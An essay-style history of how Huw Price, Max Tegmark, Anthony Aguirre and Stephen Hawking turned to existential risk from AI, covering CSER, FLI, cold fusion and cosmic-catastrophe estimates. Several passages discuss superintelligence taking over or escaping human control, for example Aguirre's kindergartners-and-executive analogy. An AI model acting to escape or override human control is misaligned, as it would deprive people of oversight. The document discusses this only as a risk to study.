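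Price's own opinion should be discounted in the same way. He told Sergay that he put the risks from AI and from synthetic biology each somewhere between "naught" and 10% for the century, but immediately added that he was a philosopher and that most of his estimate came from talking to people who knew more. Someone who had already listened to those people would learn little from his figure. The discount doesn't apply to his three propositions and his replies to critics, because anyone can check them. His estimate is well below the roughly one in four that Tallinn gave in the taxi, even though Price defined existential outcomes broadly enough to include a return to the "dark ages".

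### Reputation traps

Price has told the taxi story repeatedly. The Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* traces his interest to "a chance encounter with Jaan Tallinn". He told the story again in 2022 on the podcast Keep Talking. Riley's notes for the episode, *Huw Price*, list the meeting with Tallinn, the founding of the centre and a near-catastrophe in 1962. The accounts agree about the order of events, but they all come from Price.

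Price has also become interested in why he had to meet someone like Tallinn before he acted. In 2015 CSER won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project with five parts, one of which was about reputation in science. The application adopted the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists are under strong pressure to work within the accepted framework. This usually does no lasting harm, because good ideas from the fringe are eventually accepted, but with an extreme risk the delay could do great harm. In 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity on how to protect useful mavericks, and invited some researchers who had worked on AI risk, nanotechnology risk and geoengineering to describe how they had been treated.

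His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than chemistry could explain, and they concluded that nuclei were fusing at close to room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. Price says the subject then fell into a "reputation trap", in which scientists won't examine new evidence for fear of looking like cranks, and those who still take the subject seriously can't make their case because nobody respectable will listen.

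Late in 2011, a few months after the taxi ride, Price bet a physicist friend a dinner over two claims from Italy, one that some neutrinos travelled faster than light and the other that an engineer, Andrea Rossi, had a working cold-fusion reactor. The friend thought the neutrinos more believable because respectable scientists had measured them. Price preferred Rossi, because faster-than-light particles would overturn relativity, while atomic nuclei are known to hold enormous amounts of energy and Rossi needed only an unknown way to release it. They agreed to split the bill if both claims proved false. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened optical cable. In 2015 Price thought that fraud and a large measurement error were both looking less likely as explanations of Rossi's results. Rossi and his American backers later fought each other in court, and he has still not produced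 a reactor that other scientists accept, so his claim was probably false too.

Price already knew the argument he heard in Copenhagen, but it began to matter to him when Tallinn, a man with a good reputation, took it seriously. With Rossi, he set reputation aside and judged the physics. Both times he was willing to consider ideas his peers would not. Anyone who does this will find some neglected truths and also many false claims like Rossi's. Price writes that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded, but he still wants somebody to examine them.

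Critics questioned whether Price was the right person to call for another look at cold fusion. The blog Why Evolution Is True, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), pointed out that he was a philosopher and not a physicist, and named his funder in the headline. Google provided a more awkward test when it paid several major laboratories to re-examine cold fusion and published the mainly negative results in 2019. Price counts the programme as a success because scientists can now work on the subject openly and have won public grants for it. That is fair if the aim was to get people to look, but it also shows how far a subject's reputation can improve while the evidence for it stays poor. The same caution applies to CSER, whose founders helped make AI risk respectable by similar means.

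### The Leverhulme Centre

In 2016 Price became academic director of a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he describes as a spin-off from CSER. According to Price's curriculum vitae (2022), he directed both centres until 2018, when he left the CSER post, and stayed at the Leverhulme Centre until 2021.

He calls his part in the two centres "academic engineering". He doesn't claim expertise in AI, and sees his job as building the communities that the problem will need, linking university departments with each other and with governments and technology companies. When people objected that nobody could study the future of intelligence without knowing what intelligence was, he gave the same pragmatist's answer as in 2013.

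The Leverhulme Centre studies more than the dangers of AI. Price explained to Sergay that the designer of a self-driving car knows the goal is to get safely and efficiently from A to B. With AI as a whole, people want to travel safely but have very little idea where B is. Under this framing, a researcher who thinks the existential risk is zero still has a reason to join. It also let Price bring together people who study present harms, such as unfair algorithms, and people who worry about superintelligence, a combination he has defended ever since.

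### Big bang, low bar

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. Price replied first with CSER's new director, in Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*, and then alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). There he finally explained that he counted ignorance as a reason to worry because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this principle as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and suggested "big bang, low bar".

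Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds people responsible for considering the consequences of their errors. An emergency room admits many patients with harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the burden of proof falls on the side whose error would do more harm. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss existential risk from AI carry a much heavier burden than people who want to study it, even when both sides include experts.

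Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued for hours against launching in the cold, because the rubber seals might fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers expected something like one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect, since the booster engineers had designed the part they were warning about.

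He then asks how safe AI would have to be, using airliners as a crude guide. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, airliners have roughly one accident per ten million flights. He treats that as the most risk anyone could accept from a technology that threatens the species. That rate is per flight, but Price doesn't say whether his limit for AI covers one new system, a year or the whole century, which greatly affects how strict it is.

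The principle is more useful for justifying the study of a danger than for choosing which dangers to study. If saving one life is worth a given cost, then a study at that cost that could reduce a danger to eight billion people by a thousandth is worth doing whenever the danger is likelier than one in eight million. Too many imaginable disasters would pass this test, as they would under Tallinn's claim that any probability above zero deserves attention. Price recognises that time and money are limited, and recommends that people studying near and distant risks from AI work together to avoid waste.

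The principle also applies to missed benefits. In his writing on cold fusion, Price argues that missing something good can be a disaster, and that for hungry sailors, failing to see an island they pass is as deadly as hitting an iceberg. He told Sergay that AI's possible outcomes include both utopia and dystopia, with not much in between. If AI might cure most diseases, abandoning it too readily is also a very serious mistake. The low bar therefore supports research into the danger, as Price says, but it can't show by itself that anyone should stop building AI.

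Price is also right that *Nature*'s editors could not have known enough to rule the danger out, and he says he was not taking a side on how large it is. The editorial's strongest point, that attention is scarce, holds even if the distant risk is not zero. Price replies that good regulation has to cover both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. With this he answers the claim that one concern must displace the other, but he leaves open how much attention each should get.

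In the 2024 essay, Price ranks four neglected ideas, which he calls elephants in the room, by how sure he is that each deserves attention. His view that hereditary monarchy conscripts children into public office comes first, followed by AI risk, the idea that quantum measurements can influence the past, and cold fusion. AI risk ranks first for potential impact. He is confident that the danger from AI needs study, but much less confident about what the study will find. He doesn't know how he acquired his taste for unpopular views, but it began long before the taxi ride. Since a workshop in 1977, he had been puzzled that physicists were ignoring the possibility of influence on the past, and he still thinks they are wrong.

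## What took Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre from cosmology to the Future of Life Institute?

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre ran the physics foundation that held the 2011 conference where Price met Tallinn. Both were cosmologists, Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Aguirre at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In January 2014 they agreed over dinner to start what became the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark has explained his reasons at length, while Aguirre has talked a great deal about what he now thinks nobody should build but little about why he joined.

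### A mostly dead universe

Tegmark gave one explanation in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*. He said that nobody could spend 25 years studying the universe without noticing how far humanity is from fulfilling its potential. Through a telescope the universe looks mostly dead, even after 13.8 billion years. People may soon have the technology to spread life through much of it, but they could also use that technology to make themselves extinct. He saw this as both an exciting opportunity and a moral responsibility.

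Bostrom had put numbers to much the same idea in *Astronomical Waste*, and both versions depend on the premise that a future without those extra lives would be a real loss. Astronomers can measure how much room there is for life, but not whether filling it would be good or how likely people are to lose the chance. In 2002 Bostrom also considered a gloomier explanation for the emptiness, that civilisations like ours may usually destroy themselves. Tegmark mostly treats the emptiness as room to grow.

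Some people share Tegmark's vision but not his worry about AI. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a party in California in July 2015 at which Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk into the small hours. Page thought that life would have to become digital to spread through the Galaxy, and that the result would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. His main worries were that fear of AI would delay this future or lead the military to take over the technology. Musk kept asking why he was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. They disagreed about how digital minds would behave, a question astronomy can't answer.

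### A dozen near-misses

Tegmark learned about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, before he became a cosmologist, and has worried ever since that the power of technology is growing faster than people's wisdom in managing it. His first book, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), is mainly about physics but includes a chapter on this worry. He told Wiblin and Harris that physicists are proud of having given the world lasers and computers but feel guilty about its roughly 13,000 nuclear weapons. He also said that accidents had almost started a nuclear war about a dozen times.

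Getting through a dozen near-misses without a war doesn't show that the danger is small. If each had carried a 25% chance of war, the chance of getting through all twelve would be about 3%, so the risk was probably lower than 25%. But at 10% each, the chance is $0.9^{12}\approx 28\%$, so avoiding war would not have been very surprising. At that risk, war would be almost certain if the accidents continued for centuries. In 2017, FLI gave its first Future of Life Award to Vasili Arkhipov, who helped prevent a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

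The observer selection effect makes only a small difference for nuclear war, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could report it. It matters much more for a disaster that would kill everyone, a problem Tegmark had worked on with Bostrom nine years before he founded FLI.

### What the Earth's age says about cosmic disasters

Tegmark and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* in 2005, the year Bostrom founded FHI. An extended version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), gives the full reasoning. They began the work at a workshop that two physicists organised with the John Templeton Foundation. Some people had feared that a new accelerator at Brookhaven, near New York, might create a black hole or a strangelet, or make the vacuum decay. A team of physicists had argued, as Hut and Rees did in 1983, that more violent collisions happen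 in nature all the time and we are still here.

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that our own survival does not show that such catastrophes are rare. Even if the vacuum decayed in a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years, anyone looking back would be living in a place it had missed. To avoid this bias, they first looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune still have their masses, so none has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers also see many stars more than ten billion years old.

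This evidence doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light. We would see it destroy another star only at the moment it destroyed us too. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed.

1. Suppose decay strikes any given region at a constant average rate of once every $\tau$ years. The chance that the region survives for a time $t$ is then $e^{-t/\tau}$.
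2. Before anyone can observe anything, the region has to survive from the Big Bang until a planet forms, and then until observers evolve on it.
3. The wait after formation is equally dangerous for early and late planets, so it cancels out when one compares them. Only the wait before formation makes a difference.
4. The share of observers whose planets formed at time $t$ is therefore proportional to

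$$f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $f(t)$ is the rate at which habitable planets form.

Suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If $\tau$ is a billion years, the early planets are $e^4\approx 55$ times as likely to lie in a region that has survived, and only about 1 observer in 56 lives on a late planet. If decay never happens, half of all observers live on late planets. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an existing estimate of $f(t)$, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out a $\tau$ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They rounded the second figure to a limit of one catastrophe per billion years.

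Like the doomsday argument, the calculation assumes that we are typical observers, but it uses the dates when planets formed instead of birth ranks. It is less sensitive to the choice of reference class because the time observers take to evolve cancels out.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found a serious mistake in the original argument. He pointed out in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. Early and late planets then face the same risk from the day they form, so the risk cancels out in step 3 and we can't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The date helps only if the disaster would also have ruined the region before the planet formed. In the extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date only for vacuum decay, which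 meets his condition. For black holes and strangelets, they rely on the surviving planets and stars.

Kent also objected to Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of the risk from accelerators. Brookhaven's physicists thought that natural collisions would set off such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion and called it "reassuringly small". Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions the factor was ten, not a thousand. He also thought that a one in a trillion chance of destroying the Earth was not obviously acceptable. With six billion people alive, it amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, or 0.6 with the smaller factor, before counting future generations. Bostrom had made the point about future generations himself two years earlier.

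The limit doesn't apply to disasters that people cause with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered germs. The two men wrote that "we still have plenty to worry about" and cited Leslie, Bostrom and Rees. If nature almost never sterilises a planet, any serious danger of extinction this century must come mainly from people. So Tegmark had come across the main arguments about existential risk by 2005, but he doesn't say in his account of FLI's founding that Bostrom persuaded him to act.

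### The argument from physics

Tegmark's most distinctive argument is about intelligence. In the abstract for Tegmark (2018), a talk with the same title as his book *Life 3.0*, he describes intelligence as "simply a certain kind of information processing performed by elementary particles moving around". The argument can be put together from the book and the 2022 interview.

1. Intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals, and it works by processing information.
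2. Information processing doesn't depend on the material that does it. The same program can run on chips from different makers, and neurons and silicon are two more options.
3. A brain is a collection of quarks and electrons that happen to be arranged in a way that processes information well.
4. Evolution arranged them under severe limits. A brain has to assemble and repair itself, use only common kinds of atoms and run on about 25 watts.
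5. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the result were the best arrangement that the laws of physics allow.
6. Better arrangements are therefore possible, and a superintelligence would break no law of physics.

The argument resembles Price's claim that human intelligence is an accident of biology. Some philosophers would object to the second step because they think consciousness depends on living tissue. Tegmark avoids this objection much as Price did, by defining intelligence as what a system can accomplish.

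A rough calculation supports the fifth step. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 25 watts is enough for about $8\times10^{21}$ erasures a second. The brain's connections probably pass fewer than $10^{15}$ signals a second. Each signal involves more than erasing one bit, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large. The calculation doesn't show whether a machine that computed closer to the physical limit would also think better.

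Tegmark also argues that engineers can match the brain without first understanding it. They built aeroplanes about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird. Birds are complicated because they evolved to do more than fly, and he expects that there are likewise much easier ways to build a human-level machine than to copy a brain. But aeroplanes beat birds only at some things, and none can land on a twig or refuel on seeds. Machines might be just as uneven, far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others.

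He has mostly been right on this point. In 2022 he described a language model that could name the capital of the state east of the one containing the mountain with the faces on it. He said that seven years earlier, many researchers would have thought this required fundamental breakthroughs. Companies got there mainly by giving fairly simple networks more data and computing power, without understanding the brain or, in any detail, the networks themselves.

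Even if all six steps are right, the argument shows only that superintelligence is possible, not when it might arrive. In 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and he could have accepted all six steps and still believed this. For dates, Tegmark turns to surveys of AI researchers, who in 2022 tended to expect human-level AI within decades. How reliable those surveys are depends on how good the researchers are at forecasting.

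Tegmark uses Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to argue that progress would then speed up. He told Wiblin and Harris that a machine able to do AI research might cut the time needed for each new generation from two years to two weeks, then to two days, two hours and two minutes. The first five generations would then take little more than two years, and progress would soon reach physical limits. But he went on to call any steady doubling an explosion, and a machine that doubled its ability every two years would be only 32 times as able after ten years. That slower pace would leave people much more time to correct mistakes.

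The argument from physics doesn't show that superintelligence would be dangerous either, as Page's optimism makes clear. Tegmark bases his case for the danger on politics. Doctors linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the tobacco companies were rich enough to hold off regulation for decades. He thinks a regulator is in trouble whenever it has less money or power than whatever it regulates, and people would be in that position with a machine smarter than they are. The comparison explains why people might fail to correct a harmful machine, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to do harm, as profit did for the tobacco companies.

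His other political worry does not depend on machines having goals of their own. He asks people to imagine their least favourite political leader controlling the best AI and, gradually, the planet. Even someone who thinks machines will always do as they are told has reason to worry about an ambitious person controlling them.

### January 2014

Tegmark made a New Year's resolution for 2014 to stop complaining about anything unless he thought seriously about what he could do to change it. One of his complaints was that people weren't taking AI safety seriously. In the 2022 interview he called the resolution "put up or shut up" and gave its date as a year later.

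Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, spent much of his January book tour discussing a non-profit organisation. She insisted on a cheerful name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Future of Humanity Institute was taken, so they chose Future of Life Institute. On 22 January they had dinner with Aguirre in Santa Cruz and persuaded him to join them.

The following week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, which Google had just bought for about $650 million. The sight of a huge office full of brilliant people trying to "solve intelligence" gave him a "visceral feeling" that they might succeed. The next evening he described the plan to Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had offered up to $100,000 a year. Google's price was some evidence that well-informed people expected progress, and it was stronger evidence than the crowded office, since failed projects also employ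 talented people.

A day later Tegmark had some free time and went to the Science Museum. He saw Stephenson's Rocket, a replica lunar lander, computers going back to Babbage's mechanical calculator, and an exhibition on how scientists came to understand the mind. In the pedestrian tunnel to the Underground station, he cried. People had learned to build machines stronger than themselves, had discovered that their own bodies were machines, and were now building machines to surpass their minds. He wondered whether people were making themselves obsolete by finding out what they are.

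This scene, the most memorable in Tegmark's story, can't be why he founded FLI, because he had already made his resolution, recruited Aguirre and secured Tallinn's money. He says the thought strengthened his resolve. Five days later he and Chita-Tegmark invited Victoria Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard, to their home to hear about the plan, and she became the fifth founder.

On 15 March about thirty students, professors and other thinkers met at the couple's house. They agreed that nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change deserved attention, but that FLI's first major goal should be to make AI safety a mainstream research subject. FLI's first project was an article about AI that Tegmark wrote with Stephen Hawking and two others. Leading AI researchers met to discuss safety at the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, which Tegmark counts as a result of the resolution.

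Tegmark chooses projects by asking how much an issue matters, how likely anyone is to succeed, and whether he is especially well placed to help. Tallinn and Rees reasoned in a similar way. Tegmark divides his time among several causes because he expects diminishing returns from each. In about 2016, he also moved his MIT research group from cosmology to machine learning.

### The physicists' network

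Aguirre co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) in 2006, according to the Nobel Prize's *Nobel Week Dialogue*. So by 2014 he and Tegmark had been running a non-profit together for about eight years, which Tegmark gives as a reason for wanting Aguirre involved in the Future of Life Institute.

FQXi's 2011 conference was the occasion for Price and Tallinn's taxi ride, so the foundation had a part in CSER as well as FLI. Tegmark already called Tallinn a friend in January 2014, but he doesn't say in his account of FLI's founding where they met, so it's unclear whether FQXi introduced them.

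The two physicists' experience of giving out grants was just as useful. Musk agreed to give $10 million for AI safety research, and FLI opened its application website a week after announcing the gift. Tegmark says FLI could move that quickly only because he and Aguirre had spent a decade running similar competitions in physics. About 300 teams asked for a total of roughly $100 million, and a panel chose 37 of them.

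FQXi provided acquaintances, a habit of working together and a tolerance for questions that other scientists found odd, but the evidence here doesn't show that it made anyone worry about extinction. Tegmark had worried since he was fourteen, and Tallinn was already alarmed when he arrived at the 2011 conference. Through FQXi, several founders of CSER and FLI had been talking to one another for years before they announced that they agreed.

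### Aguirre and the forecasts nobody needed

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan published in February 2025, Aguirre said that about ten years earlier he, Tegmark and a few others had started to think about the long-term future and technologies that might transform it. AI was only "starting to work a little bit", and AGI seemed decades away, or centuries to some people. He found the subject "pleasantly abstract". He didn't credit a book or argument, or describe a moment of alarm. He seems to have joined out of curiosity, friendship and a feeling that something was coming, and his alarm grew later.

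At about the same time, Aguirre helped to start Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn a reputation for accuracy. He reasoned that anyone who wants to steer the future needs to know what is likely to happen, how an action would change the odds, and who predicts well. Ten years later he told Filan that Metaculus had been "surprisingly little" use to FLI. He said that its forecasts seldom surprised him and that nobody cared whether an event was 70% or 80% likely. He had learned more from turning vague worries into precise, answerable questions.

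A precaution that always works is worth taking when the probability of the loss, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost. If the precaution costs a twentieth of the loss, raising the probability from 70% to 80% doesn't change the decision, but raising it from 1% to 10% makes the precaution worth taking. Aguirre makes the same point when he says that the difference between 1% and 10% is huge and that people don't appreciate it. Most disputes about existential risk concern probabilities in that range.

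Aguirre said that whether Metaculus put AGI at 2030 or 2035 made quite a big difference to people working on AI safety. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. When FLI began, Aguirre had thought AGI was decades away.

### Ten kindergartners and a chief executive

Aguirre begins his case against building superintelligence by comparing people to ten kindergarten children who bring in a company's chief executive to solve their problems. The executive knows more than the children and is more persuasive and cunning, so they are in no sense in control. Aguirre told Filan that controlling superintelligence might likewise be impossible for people, though nobody knows. He thinks it unwise to build superintelligence on the assumption that someone will find a solution in time.

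We have an advantage over the children in the comparison, who didn't design the executive, because engineers choose how to train a machine and can test it before they release it. But real children with an untrustworthy guardian have teachers, police and courts to protect them, all run by adults as capable as the guardian. People facing a superintelligence would have no such protectors unless they built other machines for the job, and they would have to trust those too. Aguirre concludes only that whoever wants to build such a machine should first show that it can be controlled, which holds despite these differences.

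He wants that proof to be close to mathematical. Under a provable guarantee, engineers would prove that a system can never break a stated rule, as they already do for some small pieces of software. Tegmark has promoted the idea, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Steve Omohundro. A proof covers only the stated rule. Even if engineers proved that Tallinn's self-driving car never exceeds the speed limit, the ride would still make its passengers sick. For a superintelligence, someone would have to write down in advance everything that mustn't happen.

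Tegmark's own research might help with one part of the problem. He wants people to train an opaque system to do something clever, then extract what it has learned and put that into a system they can understand. His group wrote a program that took about an hour to work out from data on planetary motion that planets move in ellipses, which took the astronomer Johannes Kepler four years. An ellipse is easy to check, but much of what a language model learns may not reduce to a formula.

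In the meantime, Aguirre told Filan, governments should license the most powerful systems. An independent body would run or check safety tests before release, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines. The requirements would increase with a system's abilities, and weak or narrow systems would face almost none. He also wanted companies to pause work on AGI immediately because he thought they were racing each other without proper oversight. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, he argued that people should build powerful tools they can still control, rather than machines that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

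### From consensus to a pause

FLI's founders at first avoided confrontation. They kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico conference and gave it the least alarming title they could think of. The most worrying word in the resulting open letter was "pitfalls". An early description of FLI's mission, in the Berggruen Institute's *Max Tegmark*, includes supporting research, safeguarding life and developing "optimistic visions of the future".

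In 2017, at a second conference in Asilomar, California, they drew up a list of principles for AI and kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One was that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. The principle sets conditions on superintelligence but does not rule out building it. Tegmark left more optimistic than he had been in a long time, and thought he and the AI researchers were now on the same team.

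By 2022 Tegmark had changed his mind. He told Wiblin and Harris that the world was in "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that powerful AI would be hard to build, which would leave time for safety research, and that people would understand it when it came. Instead, building it had turned out to be easy enough for many companies to try, and the results were black boxes. He compared the large technology companies to the tobacco industry, and complained that academics at the main AI conference took their money without mentioning it. He also found it hard to imagine people deciding to pause to make AI safe. Less than nine months later, FLI published its letter asking for a pause.

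Tegmark's complaint about money applies in part to his own institute. Musk, its largest early donor, helped launch OpenAI within a year of making his gift, and Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and later did so in Anthropic. But FLI announced Musk's gift publicly, and the pause it asked for would have held back companies in which its supporters had a stake, so it seems unlikely that the donors had bought its opinions.

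Aguirre told Filan that FLI started as a mostly academic group that brought people together, and had become more of an advocate since the 2023 letter. It had campaigned against autonomous and nuclear weapons before, but those campaigns conflicted less directly with the plans of the big AI companies. The heads of those companies once sat smiling in the same room at FLI's meetings, he said, but some had since become bitter rivals. FLI has narrowed its focus, and now studies nuclear and biological risks mainly where they involve AI.

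The Future of Life Institute's list of concerns about AI has grown. Its June 2024 position statement covered extreme risk, pausing advanced AI, concentration of power and human empowerment. Aguirre fears that a few companies, a government or an AI could gain too much control, or that people could gradually hand their decisions to a network of AI systems until they had little say.

In October 2025 FLI organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Eight years earlier, at Asilomar, the founders had asked only that superintelligence serve everyone.

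## What convinced Stephen Hawking?

Stephen Hawking founded none of the three institutes, but he advised CSER and FLI, and he was the most famous person to warn the public about superintelligence. He was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, known for his work on black holes and for his bestseller *A Brief History of Time*. Unlike Price and Tegmark, with their stories about a taxi and a museum, he left little to explain what changed his mind, or whether anything did. But his public statements span about twenty years, so we can see which of his ideas are older than the institutes.

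| Date | Occasion | What he said about machines |
|---|---|---|
| March 1998 | Lecture at the White House | Intelligent computers could design better ones, though not soon |
| September 2001 | Interview with the German magazine *Focus* | There is a real danger that computers will take over |
| April and May 2014 | Article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | Creating AI might be the last event in human history |
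| December 2014 | BBC interview | Full AI could end the human race |
| October 2015 | Answers to readers on Reddit | The risk is competence, not malice |
| October 2016 | Speech at the Leverhulme Centre | AI will be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity |
| 2018 | *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published after his death | Much of the above again |

### Genes against chips

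In his 1998 lecture *Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking argued that *Star Trek* was wrong to show people much like us living with nearly perfect technology centuries from now. He had four reasons to expect much greater change.

1. Evolution alters DNA by chance, so it is slow. DNA gained about one bit of information a century for the first two billion years, and about one bit a year over the last few million.
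2. Computers double in speed and complexity every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. In 1998 they were still simpler than an earthworm's brain, but Hawking expected the doubling to go on until they were about as complex as a human one.
3. If complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently.
4. Intelligent computers could presumably design computers more complex and intelligent than themselves.

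The last step is Good's idea, though Hawking didn't name him. The only computing expert Hawking named was Gordon Moore of Intel. The Los Angeles Times (1998) quoted a summary of the lecture in which Hawking foresaw "self-designing computers with artificial intelligence".

Hawking was not yet warning about machines. The disaster he mentioned was nuclear war, he called himself an optimist, and he expected little of this to happen in the next hundred years. His own premises suggest a shorter wait. An earthworm has roughly 300,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion, a difference of about 18 doublings, or 27 years at 18 months each. Neurons are a crude measure of complexity, and a complex machine need not be intelligent, but he gave no reason for the longer estimate.

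By 2001 he sounded more worried. *Focus* ran its interview with him on 3 September alongside an introduction to his next book, *The Universe in a Nutshell*, as IT World Canada reported. British newspapers published the story a day earlier, with quotations translated from English into German and back. Paton Walsh (2001), in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, reported in the *Observer* that Hawking wanted people to modify their genes to stay ahead of computers, which doubled their performance "every month". Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, gave the correct figure of 18 months but also led with genetic engineering.

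KurzweilAI.net then asked Hawking for his original words, which Angelica (2001) published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. He had said that genetic engineering could improve people, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change. Computers would double in speed and memory twelve times while one altered child grew up, becoming about 4,000 times as powerful. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", and he wanted engineers to connect brains directly to computers as a matter of urgency. In October, Hawking gave almost word for word the same answer to Highfield (2001), published in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*.

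So Hawking's warning was genuine, and the newspapers had mainly distorted the remedy. Their version had some basis in what he said in 1998, that people needed to become more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones", though he denied that he was advocating genetic engineering. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil called Hawking's view of machines "essentially on target" but considered genetic engineering far too slow to help.

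### Who wrote the 2014 article?

In April 2014, Hawking, Tegmark and two colleagues (2014) published an article in the *Huffington Post*, timed for the release of *Transcendence*, a film about an AI researcher. A similar version followed in the *Independent*. The four argued that AI could bring enormous benefits, that machines might one day improve themselves explosively, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on how to control them.

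None of the authors seems to have said publicly who wrote which sentence, but much of the text can be traced. Tegmark had used several passages in *Life As We Know It*, his answer to the 2013 annual question on the website Edge. There he wrote that no physical law stops particles from computing better than they do in brains, and followed Good's 1965 idea with the "singularity" of the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He also described machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and manipulating leaders. The joint article makes these points in almost the same words.

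Other lines in the article came from Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls a talk he gave in November 2013 to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and compared the likely panic with people's indifference to superintelligence. He also told them that success in creating superintelligence would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. Both ideas appear in the article, published five months later.

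Tegmark probably put the draft together, since he supplied much of the wording and counted the article as FLI's first project. Wilczek was a Nobel laureate in physics and, like Tegmark, a professor at MIT. He had thought about a physical catastrophe before, because in 1982 he had helped to raise the question of whether empty space is stable. But no passage stands out as his or as Hawking's, and the article doesn't include Hawking's argument that evolution is too slow, which he had used in 1998 and 2001.

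Most readers nevertheless thought the article was Hawking's. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quoted him alone in its headline, and io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* welcomed a warning from "the world's most famous physicist". Tallinn had wanted this kind of support for Yudkowsky's argument.

The four authors named CSER, FHI, FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, as almost the only places doing serious research. Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. The *Independent*'s notes on the authors list their professorships, books and prizes, but don't mention these ties or that Tegmark had just founded FLI. These omissions don't weaken the argument, but a reader might have taken the authors for outsiders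 recommending other people's work.

The comparison with aliens also assumes that superintelligence was a few decades away. A message from space would give a date, but the authors offered no evidence for theirs. Russell himself pointed out another difference, that people have some say over AI. That strengthens the case for research, because preparing for AI could change what arrives.

### The BBC interview and its critics

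Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, when he told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". *Stephen Hawking on A.I* quotes him as adding that AI would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. Seven months after the joint article, he was again making his own argument from 1998.

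*Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) quoted several specialists who disagreed when the AFP news agency asked for their views. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence that technology would start to develop separately from people. He was right that there were no data, and Hawking had gone beyond what anyone knew in saying that AI *would* take off on its own, but the lack of data was no reason to be confident that it wouldn't.

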